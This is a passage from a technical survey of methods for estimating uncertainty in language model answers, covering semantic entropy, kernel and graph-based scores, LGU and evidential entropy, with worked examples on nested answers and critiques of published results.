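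A graph of entailments needs consistent labels, but consistency does not show that the labels are right. For example, a model that labelled every pair as entailment would be perfectly transitive. The check also starts from entailments the model found, so it cannot measure how many the model missed. Farquhar and colleagues cited missed entailments as their reason for adopting the lenient rule. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the NLI model captures textual rather than logical entailment, and that its errors carry over into their graphs.

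McCabe and colleagues compared whole clusterings from an NLI model with those of a human annotator. They generated 131 questions with several right answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and sampled 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. They ran the NLI model on the responses without the question. The NLI clustering agreed with the annotator on 85 per cent of pairs for questions where the annotator found several groups, and on 89 per cent where all the responses meant the same thing.

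They also tested clustering by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, with similar texts close together. Its agreement with the annotator on the questions with several groups ranged from 66 to 82 per cent, depending on the clustering method and the distance at which two responses counted as neighbours. The distance between embeddings also can't show which of two nested answers is more specific, because it is the same from "Paris" to "France" as from "France" to "Paris".

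None of these three studies measured how often an NLI model recognises nested answers as nested. Anyone who relies on the links could test this with little effort. A list of cities and their countries provides thousands of pairs whose correct label is known in both directions, and a list of dates provides similar pairs of days and years.

### Using a general language model instead

A general language model can replace the NLI model in the pairwise procedure. Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-3.5 that gives the question and two possible answers, and instructs the model to classify the first answer as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. McCabe and colleagues used the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI was retiring GPT-3.5. The results were close to those of the NLI model. Agreement with the annotator was 84 per cent on questions with several groups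 and 80 per cent on those with one. Normalised mutual information, which is higher the more one grouping reveals about the other, was 0.72 for the language model and 0.64 for the NLI model on the questions with several groups. McCabe and colleagues chose the NLI model for its lower cost.

A language model can also sort all the answers in a single call and give each group a name. The medical study *Calibrated?* takes this approach with its prompt for grouping recommended drugs. It has several attractions:

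- One call replaces up to 90 comparisons of ten answers, and every answer ends up in a group without any chain of pairwise verdicts.
- The prompt can specify the level of detail. An instruction to group the birthplace answers by city, with one group for answers that name no city, should give Paris four, Lyon two and no city four.
- A large model knows more facts. It is more likely to know that the Marais is in Paris or that two names refer to the same drug. Small NLI models often lack such knowledge in medicine and law.

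The drawbacks come from the same flexibility. If the prompt does not specify a level of detail, the model may use different levels for different questions. Conflicting instructions cause the same problem, as they did for two drugs of one class in *Calibrated?*. A list of named groups also omits the links between the groups unless the prompt requests them, for example by asking for the broader group each name belongs to. When a provider retires a hosted model, as happened with GPT-3.5, other researchers can no longer reproduce the clusters exactly.

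McCabe and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to use a language model to work out how short factual answers relate to each other. There is more reason to use one in specialised subjects and when the user needs a particular level of detail.

### Long answers that overlap only in part

Clustering whole answers stops being useful once they are longer than a sentence or two, because each one is likely to include details that the others leave out. Take these five short accounts of a composer:

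- She was born in Paris in 1958 and studied the organ.
- She was born in France in 1958.
- She was born in Paris and studied the organ.
- She was born in Lyon in 1958.
- She was born in France.

No two of the five answers entail each other in both directions, so the strict rule gives five clusters and the maximum entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61. Yet all five place her birth in France, and the only conflict is between Paris and Lyon.

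The remedy is to split the answers into separate claims and check each claim against every answer.

| Claim | Answers that support it | Silent or vaguer | Answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in France | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in 1958 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Born in Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Studied the organ | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Born in Lyon | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first column of numbers describes a bipartite graph, a network with answers on one side, claims on the other, and a line wherever an answer supports a claim. Dong and colleagues mention a method by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that scores claims by their position in such a graph. The simplest measure of position is degree, the number of lines that reach a claim. Another is PageRank, which gives a claim more weight if its lines come from well-connected answers.

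Degree handles nesting well because every answer that supports "born in Paris" also supports "born in France", so if the labels are right, the vaguer claim has at least as much support as the specific one. But degree does not show whether the other answers contradict a claim or just don't address it. "Born in Paris" and "studied the organ" both have a degree of two, even though one answer contradicts the birthplace and none contradicts the claim about the organ.

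Splitting answers into claims also has practical difficulties. Dong and colleagues point out that one answer may state in one claim what another states in two, so the claims have to be matched before they are counted. Splitting every sentence also takes many extra calls to a language model.

*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by splitting only some sentences. It samples five answers and checks each sentence of the first against the other four, averaging the NLI probabilities. If the most probable label is entailment or contradiction, it keeps the sentence whole. If the label is neutral and the average probabilities of entailment and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, a language model splits the sentence into claims, since part of it may have support. Otherwise, the method treats the sentence as irrelevant and skips it.

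Luo and colleagues found that 40 to 70 per cent of sentences were mostly neutral, so how the method treats this label matters a great deal. They tested the method on biographies and on LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and measured how closely its uncertainty scores tracked factual accuracy. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1, because higher uncertainty should go with lower accuracy. The table shows the correlations for answers from GPT-4.1-mini. LUQ is an earlier method that also checks an answer against other samples.

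| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| LUQ, whole sentences | −0.548 | −0.204 |
| LUQ, every sentence split | −0.572 | −0.327 |
| AGSC | −0.708 | −0.370 |
| AGSC without selective splitting and skipping | −0.512 | −0.292 |
| AGSC with GPT-5 as the NLI model | −0.735 | −0.405 |

AGSC also took about 60 per cent less time than splitting every sentence. The improvement with GPT-5 suggests that errors in the NLI labels limit the method. One exception to AGSC's lead was Llama3-70B on LongFact, where a variant of LUQ did marginally better (−0.178 against −0.175), though both correlations are weak.

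The skipping rule has a flaw that affects nested answers. Suppose the first of the five accounts above states each claim in its own sentence, and the NLI model is certain of every label. Of the other four accounts, one supports "born in Paris", one contradicts it and two say only "France" or give no city. The average probabilities are 0.5 for neutral and 0.25 each for entailment and contradiction, so the gap is zero and the method skips the sentence, even though the birthplace is the only point on which the accounts disagree. It keeps "studied the organ", which one account supports and none contradicts. Skipping makes sense when the other answers do not address a sentence, but an evenly disputed claim produces the same gap. The method could avoid this problem by skipping a sentence only when its entailment and contradiction probabilities are both small.

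AGSC also sorts sentences by topic, with each sentence belonging partly to several topics, and weights each topic by its share of the answer. Under the published formulas, these weights cancel out because each sentence's topic shares add up to one, so the weighted total equals the plain average over all the sentences. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing the topics weakened the correlation on LongFact from −0.370 to −0.204. Their code presumably differs from the formulas, so reimplementing the method from the paper may not reproduce their results.

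## Scoring by degrees of similarity

A clustering rule has to either merge "Paris" and "France" or separate them, and neither suits a nested pair. A graded method avoids this choice by scoring how similar each pair of answers is, usually from 0 to 1, and computing the uncertainty from all the scores.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, proposed several such scores for models that return only text. They observe that "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones, and that an NLI model's verdicts of equivalence need not be transitive. A table of similarities can accommodate both facts because it doesn't have to divide the answers into groups. (The worked examples in this section are this reference's own arithmetic and, unless they mention an error, assume an NLI model that makes none.)

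### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, extend entropy from a list of probabilities to a table of similarities. Their method, KLE, uses a matrix with one row and one column for each answer. The matrix, or kernel, must meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so "Paris" is as similar to "France" as "France" is to "Paris".
- It is positive semidefinite, which means that none of its eigenvalues is negative. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.)
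- It has unit trace, which means that the entries on its diagonal add up to 1.

The eigenvalues λ then also add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics:

KLE = −Σ λ ln λ.

The kernel for two equally likely answers with similarity s has diagonal entries of ½ and off-diagonal entries of s/2. Its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

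| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | KLE (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The score equals the semantic entropy of two separate answers when their similarity is zero, and of two merged answers when they are fully similar. As similarity increases from zero, the score falls slowly at first, and a pair that is half similar still gets about four fifths of the maximum.

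Nikitin and colleagues obtain the similarities from NLI labels in five steps.

1. For each ordered pair of answers, score the NLI label as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.
2. Add the scores for the two directions. This gives a link weight of 2 for equivalent answers, 1.5 for nested ones, 1 for two neutral labels and 0 for two contradictions.
3. Form the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where W contains the link weights and D has each answer's total weight on its diagonal.
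4. Compute the heat kernel e^(−tL). Its entries describe how much heat placed on one answer would reach another after flowing along the links for a time t.
5. Rescale the result so that each of the n diagonal entries is 1/n.

If t is large, heat spreads almost evenly and the score drops towards zero for nearly any connected sample. Nikitin and colleagues suggest a default t of 0.3, which they found worked about as well as values tuned on separate data. With this default, two equivalent answers score 0.54, two nested answers 0.60, two unrelated answers 0.65 and two contradictory answers 0.69. The order is sensible, but the range is narrow because heat has little time to flow between only two answers. Ten equivalent answers score 0.15 out of a possible 2.30.

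Nikitin and colleagues prove that KLE generalises semantic entropy. For any clustering, they build a kernel with one block per cluster and zeros elsewhere. If a cluster has m answers and probability p, every entry in its block is p/m, so the block's only nonzero eigenvalue is p. The birthplace sample (Paris four times, France three, Lyon twice, Europe once) therefore gives eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.28. The proof shows that some kernel reproduces semantic entropy, but only experiments can show whether the heat kernel predicts errors better.

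KLE with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72 per cent of the 60 combinations of 12 models and five question sets. For Llama 2 70B Chat, KLE scored 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on the biomedical set BioASQ, while semantic entropy scored 0.77 and 0.74. The advantage was clear for models trained to follow instructions but marginal for the others.

Llama 2 70B Chat gave nested answers to one question about who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism. Every reply credited the geologist James Hutton, but one gave only his name, while others added that he was Scottish, that he was also a physician, or that he published the idea in 1785. Semantic entropy was high because the clustering treated only two of the answers as equivalent. KLE was lower because it counts one-way entailment as similarity.

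### Graph Laplacian scores and their directed version

One of the scores of Lin and colleagues estimates how many different meanings a sample contains. The similarity of two answers is the average of the NLI model's entailment probabilities in the two directions. With these similarities in a matrix W, the normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D again has the row totals on its diagonal. If λ now stands for the eigenvalues of L, the score is

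U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ).

When the answers form groups with full similarity inside each group and none between groups, L has one zero eigenvalue per group and its other eigenvalues are 1, so U equals the number of groups. Partial similarities give values in between. Unlike entropy, the score does not depend on the sizes of separate groups, so nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Lyon" score 2, the same as five of each.

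Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* that averaging the two directions discards the difference between them. Their method, D-UE, keeps a separate entailment probability for each direction and divides each row of the resulting matrix by its total, which gives the transition probabilities of a random walk from each answer to the answers it entails. D-UE then subtracts this matrix from the identity matrix I and applies the same formula for U to the eigenvalues of the result.

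Suppose each of two answers entails itself with probability 1, the first entails the second with probability p, and the second entails the first with probability q. The symmetric score is 2/(1 + a), where a is the average of p and q, and the directed score is 1/(1 + p) + 1/(1 + q).

| Pair | p and q | Symmetric score | Directed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested | 1 and 0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
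| NLI model unsure in both directions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Unrelated or contradictory | 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

Unlike the symmetric score, the directed score can distinguish nested answers from pairs the NLI model is unsure about. But it does so by scoring nested answers more like unrelated ones, which is wrong if the user would accept the vaguer answer. Both scores use only entailment, so they don't distinguish contradictory answers from unrelated ones.

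Three samples from the first section show what this means for ten answers. The answers in the first sample can all be true. The second is the birthplace sample, and the third names four different cities. The scores have different scales, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Score | All can be true | Birthplace sample | Four cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
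| KLE with the heat kernel | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.91 |
| Symmetric Laplacian | 1.55 | 1.81 | 4 |
| D-UE without its text-similarity term | 2.48 | 2.58 | 4 |

All three graded scores rank the samples correctly, but D-UE barely separates the first two. In these samples, D-UE is the sum, over the ten answers, of 1 divided by the number of answers each one entails, including itself. "Europe" entails only itself, so this one vague answer adds 1, as much as the four "Paris" answers together add in the sample of four cities. The conflict between "Paris" and "Lyon" changes the total much less.

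The full version of D-UE adds the share of words that two answers have in common. Before scoring, a language model rewrites fragments as complete claims. For a question about how many students became heroes, it expanded "Three high" to "Three high school students became heroes". Complete claims make entailment easier to detect, but the model may add details that the original answer lacked.

Da and colleagues put D-UE and several existing scores on a common scale, averaged D-UE with each of them, and tested the combinations on GPT-3.5's answers to CoQA. Adding D-UE raised the AUROC of a simple count of clusters from 0.510 to 0.666, which is still below the 0.677 that the symmetric Laplacian score reached alone. Adding D-UE to the symmetric score raised its AUROC only to 0.681, and the word overlap or the rewriting may account for some of that increase, so the result is weak evidence that direction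 helps.

The choice of score still strongly affects which questions rank as most uncertain. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the tenth of questions that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain with the tenth that the symmetric Laplacian score ranked highest. Of the questions on either list, 13.4% were on both, so the lists shared fewer than a quarter of their questions. Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on D-UE, argue that all these scores, including those that use graded similarities, are forms of clustering and measure consistency rather than truth.

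### Nearest neighbours and structural entropy

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, skip the eigenvalues and work directly with the similarities f between answers:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ).

The score is low when most answers have close neighbours. The parameter τ controls how strongly the closest neighbours affect the score, and a large τ makes the score depend on the average similarity. The default similarity function f is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. With one choice of f, the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy.

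Across five question sets, SNNE's average AUROC was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than that of discrete semantic entropy for all six models tested. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the emphasis on close neighbours. For Phi-3-mini, SNNE's AUROC was 0.83 at τ = 100, where it ranks questions almost exactly by average word overlap. But Nguyen and colleagues report only 0.75 for an older score they also describe as average word overlap, so the two implementations presumably differ in some other way.

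The test may also favour SNNE, because it counted answers as correct if they shared enough words with the reference answer. A score based on word overlap could predict which answers would be marked correct without predicting which were true. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar word-overlap measure with human judgements of one-sentence answers and found 62 per cent agreement, against 94 per cent for GPT-5-mini's judgements. The problem is probably smaller for the shorter answers that Nguyen and colleagues used.

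SeSE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a directed graph in which the weight from one answer to another is the probability of entailment plus half the probability of neutral. A random walk on this graph is more likely to move from "Paris" to "France" than from "France" to "Paris". The method then arranges the answers in a tree, with small groups inside larger ones, so that the description of the walk is as short as possible.

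Each group in the tree adds an amount proportional to −g log₂(v/v′), where g is how often the walk enters the group from outside, v is the share of the walk's steps that end in the group, and v′ is the same share for the next larger group. The sum, called the structural entropy, is low if the walk tends to stay in the same groups for many steps. An algorithm starts with every answer directly under the root and keeps joining groups while this lowers the sum, up to a maximum number of levels. With only one level and a suitable graph of clusters, structural entropy equals semantic entropy.

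Zhao and colleagues tested SeSE on 20 combinations of four models and five question sets. Its AUROC was on average 3.5 per cent higher than KLE's. Part of the gain may come from using a different NLI model, because the paper is inconsistent about which one SeSE used. One passage lists SeSE among the methods that used GPT-5-mini to judge entailment, and another implies that it used the same small model as KLE.

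For long answers, SeSE applies the tree to a graph that links each claim to the answers that support it, and scores each claim separately. On 7,407 claims written by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, SeSE's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for a version of discrete semantic entropy adapted to claims.

### What a symmetric similarity leaves out

A single number can't show why two answers are similar. "Paris" and "France" might have a similarity of 0.5, and so might two dates that differ only in the month, though the two places can both be correct answers and the two dates can't. KLE is 0.56 in both cases. If one of the two answers is right, a system could safely reply "France" in the first case, but either date it gave in the second could still be wrong.

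Word overlap can score contradictory answers as more similar than compatible ones. ROUGE-L gives "22 March 1958" and "1958" a similarity of 0.5, but "22 March 1958" and "22 May 1958" a similarity of 0.67. "Paris" and "France" get 0, the same as "Paris" and "Lyon". SNNE with its default settings therefore cannot recognise the nesting in the birthplace sample. Measures of relatedness in meaning can have a similar problem. Nikitin and colleagues note that their notion of similarity may extend to antonyms. A treatment that "raises" blood pressure is closely related in meaning to one that "lowers" it, although the two answers contradict each other.

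NLI labels reduce the problem because KLE gives contradictory answers a link weight of zero, but the heat kernel partly undoes this. In the birthplace sample, "Paris" and "Lyon" both entail "France" and "Europe", so heat flows between the two cities through those answers and gives them a similarity of 0.49. Vague answers can thus make incompatible ones look alike, though less so than under the lenient clustering rule. Logical graph uncertainty and evidential semantic entropy address the objection by scoring the relations themselves.

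The usual defense of graded scores is that they cope better with NLI errors. If the NLI model wrongly labels one direction of entailment between two equivalent answers as neutral, semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, while KLE rises only from 0.54 to 0.60. Such errors are common enough to matter. Nikitin and colleagues cite an average agreement of 0.80 between the NLI model DeBERTa and human raters, compared with 0.87 between the raters.

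The best evidence for the reply comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used a stronger judge, GPT-5-mini, to form the clusters for semantic entropy and a small DeBERTa model to supply the labels for KLE. KLE still had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy for all four models.

| Model | Semantic entropy with GPT-5-mini | KLE with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.81 |
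| Qwen-3-4B | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Results are less consistent when the scores being compared use the same NLI model. In the CoQA test by Da and colleagues, the symmetric Laplacian score did much better than the number of clusters, but Nguyen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. In their tests, KLE with the heat kernel matched discrete semantic entropy for two models and did slightly worse for four.

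Answer length may explain part of this disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to answer "as briefly as possible", while Nikitin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues asked for a sentence. Sentences leave more room for extra details that semantic entropy wrongly counts as disagreement. If so, some of KLE's advantage comes from giving partial credit to nested answers, not from tolerating labeling errors. Poor labels can also harm graded scores, since Zhao and colleagues found that SeSE performed badly on long answers when DeBERTa judged the entailments. None of these comparisons tested error tolerance directly by replacing a known share of correct NLI labels with wrong ones and measuring how quickly each score deteriorates.

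## Scoring by what entails and what contradicts what

Logical graph uncertainty (LGU), by Dong and colleagues, and evidential semantic entropy (EVSE), by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, use the logical relations between answers instead of their degree of similarity.

Neither method treats "Paris" and "France" as rivals, but they disagree about what "France" tells us. LGU counts it as full support for "Paris", and also as full support for "Lyon" if that is in the sample. EVSE counts it as support for somewhere in France, which may be a place that no sampled answer names. When most answers are vague, LGU can therefore indicate certainty where EVSE indicates doubt. (The worked examples below, and the averages and counts taken over published results, are this reference's own arithmetic unless a source is named. Entropies are in nats.)

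### How LGU works

LGU starts from the same semantic clusters as semantic entropy and adds the one-way entailments and the contradictions that semantic entropy ignores.

1. Draw an arrow from each cluster to every cluster it entails, such as from "Paris" to "France".
2. Find the roots, which are the clusters that no other cluster entails. These are the most specific answers in the sample.
3. For each root, add its own probability to the probabilities of all the clusters it entails. The total is the root's support.
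4. Divide the supports by their sum and take the entropy. Dong and colleagues call this implication graph entropy, or IGE.
5. Work out the density d, which is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other. If there is only one root, d is zero.
6. Multiply: LGU = (1 + d) × IGE.

The birthplace sample (Paris four times, France three, Lyon twice, Europe once) has two roots, "Paris" and "Lyon". Support is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6 for "Lyon". These add up to 1.4 because "France" and "Europe" count towards both cities. Dividing each by 1.4 gives shares of 0.57 and 0.43, with an entropy of 0.68. The two cities contradict each other, so d is 1 and the score doubles to 1.37.

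LGU uses contradiction as well as entailment, unlike D-UE, the directed score by Da and colleagues. Two examples from Dong and colleagues show what entailment and contradiction each add. Asked which Greek god gave Cassandra the gift of prophecy, a model answered "Apollo" in several forms, one of which added that Apollo is the god of prophecy. Semantic entropy was 0.17 and LGU was zero. Asked how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics, the model gave answers from twice, which is correct, to ten times, often with invented years. Semantic entropy was 2.26 and LGU was 3.42.

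### Testing LGU's claims against its definition

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with years in the 1920s, but their definition doesn't give the result they describe. They say that specific years that all imply "in the 1920s" collapse onto a single root, so IGE stays low. Under the definition, the arrows run from each year to the decade, so each year is its own root. Suppose a sample contains "the 1920s" four times and 1920, 1926 and 1929 twice each. Each year has a support of 0.6, so IGE is ln 3, or 1.10. The years exclude one another, which doubles the score to 2.20, well above the semantic entropy of 1.33. The answers collapse onto one root only if a single answer entails all the others, as when the sample contains just "1926" and "the 1920s".

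LGU thus measures uncertainty at the finest level of detail in the sample. In the birth date example, nine of the ten answers fall in 1958, but the four distinct dates exclude one another and LGU is 2.56, twice the semantic entropy. Adding "1958" to the sample would not make LGU reflect the agreement on the year, because LGU would assign that answer's probability to the three dates in 1958.

Another claim is that LGU "reduces exactly to SE" (semantic entropy) when no answer entails another. This is true only if no two answers contradict each other either. If the answers are four different cities, none entails another but each contradicts the rest, so LGU is again double the semantic entropy.

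LGU sometimes does worse than semantic entropy, although Dong and colleagues say it always does at least as well. In their own results, LGU has a lower AUROC in 4 of 32 combinations of model and question set, by at most 0.004. The difference in calibration is sometimes larger. For Falcon-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is 0.151 for LGU and 0.087 for semantic entropy.

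Dong and colleagues argue for multiplying by the density instead of adding it because adding it would produce a nonzero uncertainty score even for a sample with a single root. Under their default definition it would not, because the density of such a sample is zero. The argument does hold for nearly unanimous samples. If one city has 99 per cent of the support and a rival has 1 per cent, adding the density would raise the score by 1, while multiplying raises it by only 0.06.

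The density also has a weakness, since it counts pairs of roots but ignores how probable the roots are and how many there are. Suppose a model answers "Paris" five times and "Lyon" five times. LGU is 1.39. If one "Lyon" is replaced with "in a hospital", which overlaps with both cities, the sample is more varied and semantic entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.94. But only one of the three pairs of roots is now contradictory, so the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.33 and LGU falls to 1.26.

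### Evidence theory

EVSE comes from evidence theory, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory extends probability theory by letting us assign probability to a set of possibilities without specifying how it is divided among them.

The theory begins with a frame of discernment, Θ, which is a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes each element of the frame as a possible answer to a question, so the frame is much like the partition from the theory of questions. A mass function m gives every subset of the frame a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, and all the numbers add up to 1.

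*Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) describes the mass m(A) as the belief committed exactly to A, which means that none of it is committed to a smaller subset of A. If "France" has a mass of 0.3, then 0.3 of the evidence supports France without singling out any place within it. Ordinary probability is the special case in which only single elements have mass.

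*Plausible reasoning from spatial observations* (2013) gives the ability to separate randomness from ignorance as a main advantage of the theory. For a coin known to be fair, heads and tails each have a mass of 0.5. For a coin about which nothing is known, the set {heads, tails} has a mass of 1. Ordinary probability would usually assign 0.5 to each side in both cases.

Two quantities summarise the evidence for a set A:

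- Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside A. This evidence guarantees A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass of the sets that share at least one element with A. This evidence is compatible with A.

In the birthplace sample, the frame needs four elements: Paris, Lyon, elsewhere in France, and elsewhere in Europe. A fifth element, for the rest of the world, has no support unless some probability went unsampled. The table shows the belief and plausibility of several places.

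| Place | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Elsewhere in France | 0 | 0.4 |
| Anywhere in France | 0.9 | 1 |
| Anywhere in Europe | 1 | 1 |

The plausibilities of Paris and Lyon equal their supports in LGU. Evidence theorists also sometimes turn plausibilities into probabilities by dividing each single element's plausibility by the sum for all single elements. This method is called the plausibility transformation, and *Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (2020) cites a 2006 article about it. LGU does much the same but leaves out "elsewhere in France" (plausibility 0.4) and "elsewhere in Europe" (0.1). It therefore assumes that the birthplace is one of the sampled cities, which the answer "France" does not justify.

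Other AI researchers use the same quantities. *InfoGatherer* (2026), which describes a system that looks for evidence and asks its user questions, measures ignorance by the mass on the whole frame. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the plausibilities of single hypotheses, which are easy to combine by multiplication.

### How EVSE works

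To compute an entropy, EVSE has to turn the mass function back into ordinary probabilities. It uses the pignistic probability (from the Latin *pignus*, a stake in a bet), which divides the mass of each set equally among its elements:

BetP(θ) = Σ m(A)/|A|,

where the sum runs over all sets A that contain the element θ, and |A| is the number of elements in A. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compute the score in five steps.

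1. Sample several answers and record the probability the model gave to each.
2. Group the equivalent answers and keep the one-way entailments between groups, using the cycle-merging method described earlier.
3. Build the smallest frame that can represent every group as a set and every entailment as one set inside another. Add one element for all other possible answers.
4. Give each group's probability to its set as mass. Give the probability of all the answers that were never sampled to the whole frame.
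5. Compute the pignistic probabilities and take their entropy.

If the sampling frequencies in the birthplace example stand in for the model's probabilities and nothing went unsampled, the masses divide as follows.

| Element | From "Paris" | From "Lyon" | From "France" | From "Europe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.325 |
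| Elsewhere in France | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Elsewhere in Europe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The entropy of the totals is 1.06, compared with a semantic entropy of 1.28. If the sampled answers had only 80 per cent of the model's probability, the other 20 per cent would go to the whole frame, including the element for the rest of the world. EVSE would then rise to 1.29.

Semantic entropy is unaffected by this difference, because it rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to add up to 1. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues show this with two versions of their question about whose coronation the march "Crown Imperial" was written for. The sampled answers have 80 per cent of the probability in one version and 40 per cent in the other, divided among them in the same proportions. Semantic entropy is 1.07 in both versions, while EVSE is 1.27 in the first and 1.52 in the second.

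Unsampled probability can matter even when all the sampled answers agree. Falcon-40b-instruct wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character. It also correctly gave "albedo" as the astronomical term for a body's reflective ability. Semantic entropy was zero for both questions, and nesting did not affect either EVSE score. The unsampled probability was 0.20 for the wrong answer and 0.10 for the right one, so EVSE was higher for the wrong answer (0.33 against 0.20).

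The method has three limitations:

- It needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.
- It suits only short answers. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so nearly all the mass goes to the whole frame. This can happen with short answers too. When Falcon-40b-instruct wrongly named Mount Everest as the peak farthest from the Earth's centre, 99.8 per cent of the probability went unsampled. EVSE was 1.79, or ln 6, which is simply the maximum for a frame of six elements.
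- It does not use contradictions. If neither of two answers entails the other, EVSE gives them separate elements, so it treats "a painter" and "a Frenchman" as mutually exclusive, just like "Paris" and "Lyon".

### Conflict and non-specificity

EVSE mixes two kinds of uncertainty that evidence theory can measure separately. Conflict is support for answers that exclude each other. Non-specificity is support for answers too vague to single one out. Ronald Yager proposed a measure of conflict in 1983, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade studied a measure of non-specificity in 1987:

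conflict = −Σ m(A) ln Pl(A),

non-specificity = Σ m(A) ln |A|.

An answer adds to the conflict only if some of the evidence contradicts it, which makes its plausibility less than 1. In the birthplace sample, "Paris" and "Lyon" add to the conflict, but "France" and "Europe" do not. The conflict is −0.4 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.6 = 0.19. The non-specificity comes only from "France", a set of three elements, and "Europe", a set of four, and is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.1 ln 4 = 0.47. The two figures do not add up to EVSE, which is the entropy of a different distribution.

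The next table compares all five measures on seven samples of ten answers each, again assigning no probability to unsampled answers. The first three samples are the birthplace sample and its two earlier variants.

| Sample | Semantic entropy | LGU | EVSE | Conflict | Non-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 4, France 3, Île-de-France 2, Europe 1 | 1.28 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Paris 4, France 3, Lyon 2, Europe 1 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
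| Paris 4, Marseille 3, Lyon 2, Lille 1 | 1.28 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 22 March 1958 9, 1958 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1958 9, 22 March 1958 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1958 8, 22 March 1958 1, 19 May 1958 1 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 1958 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LGU and EVSE both rank the three birthplace samples correctly, which semantic entropy cannot do, but LGU spreads them much further apart. EVSE gives the first sample 0.98, close to the 1.06 it gives the birthplace sample, even though the first sample's answers can all be true at once.

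Researchers do not agree on how to measure conflict. *A Note on the Measure of Discord* (2013) observes that the proposed measures all equal Shannon entropy when only single elements have mass, and considers which of them generalises it correctly. It finds a defect in one measure and introduces a new one. The choice of measure greatly affects the scores for nested answers. For the birthplace sample, Yager's measure gives 0.19, one by Ulrich Höhle that uses belief instead of plausibility gives 0.72, and one by Hung Nguyen that uses only the masses gives 1.28, the same as semantic entropy. For the four cities, all three give 1.28. Yager's measure seems the best fit here, since it is zero whenever every answer is compatible with all the others.

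### What a vague answer signals

The scores disagree most on the sample with "1958" nine times and "22 March 1958" once. LGU is zero, which indicates complete certainty. EVSE is 0.69, almost the maximum for its two possibilities, "22 March 1958" and "another day in 1958". Semantic entropy is between them at 0.33. If nine answers give the full date and one gives only the year, EVSE falls to 0.20, while LGU and semantic entropy stay the same.

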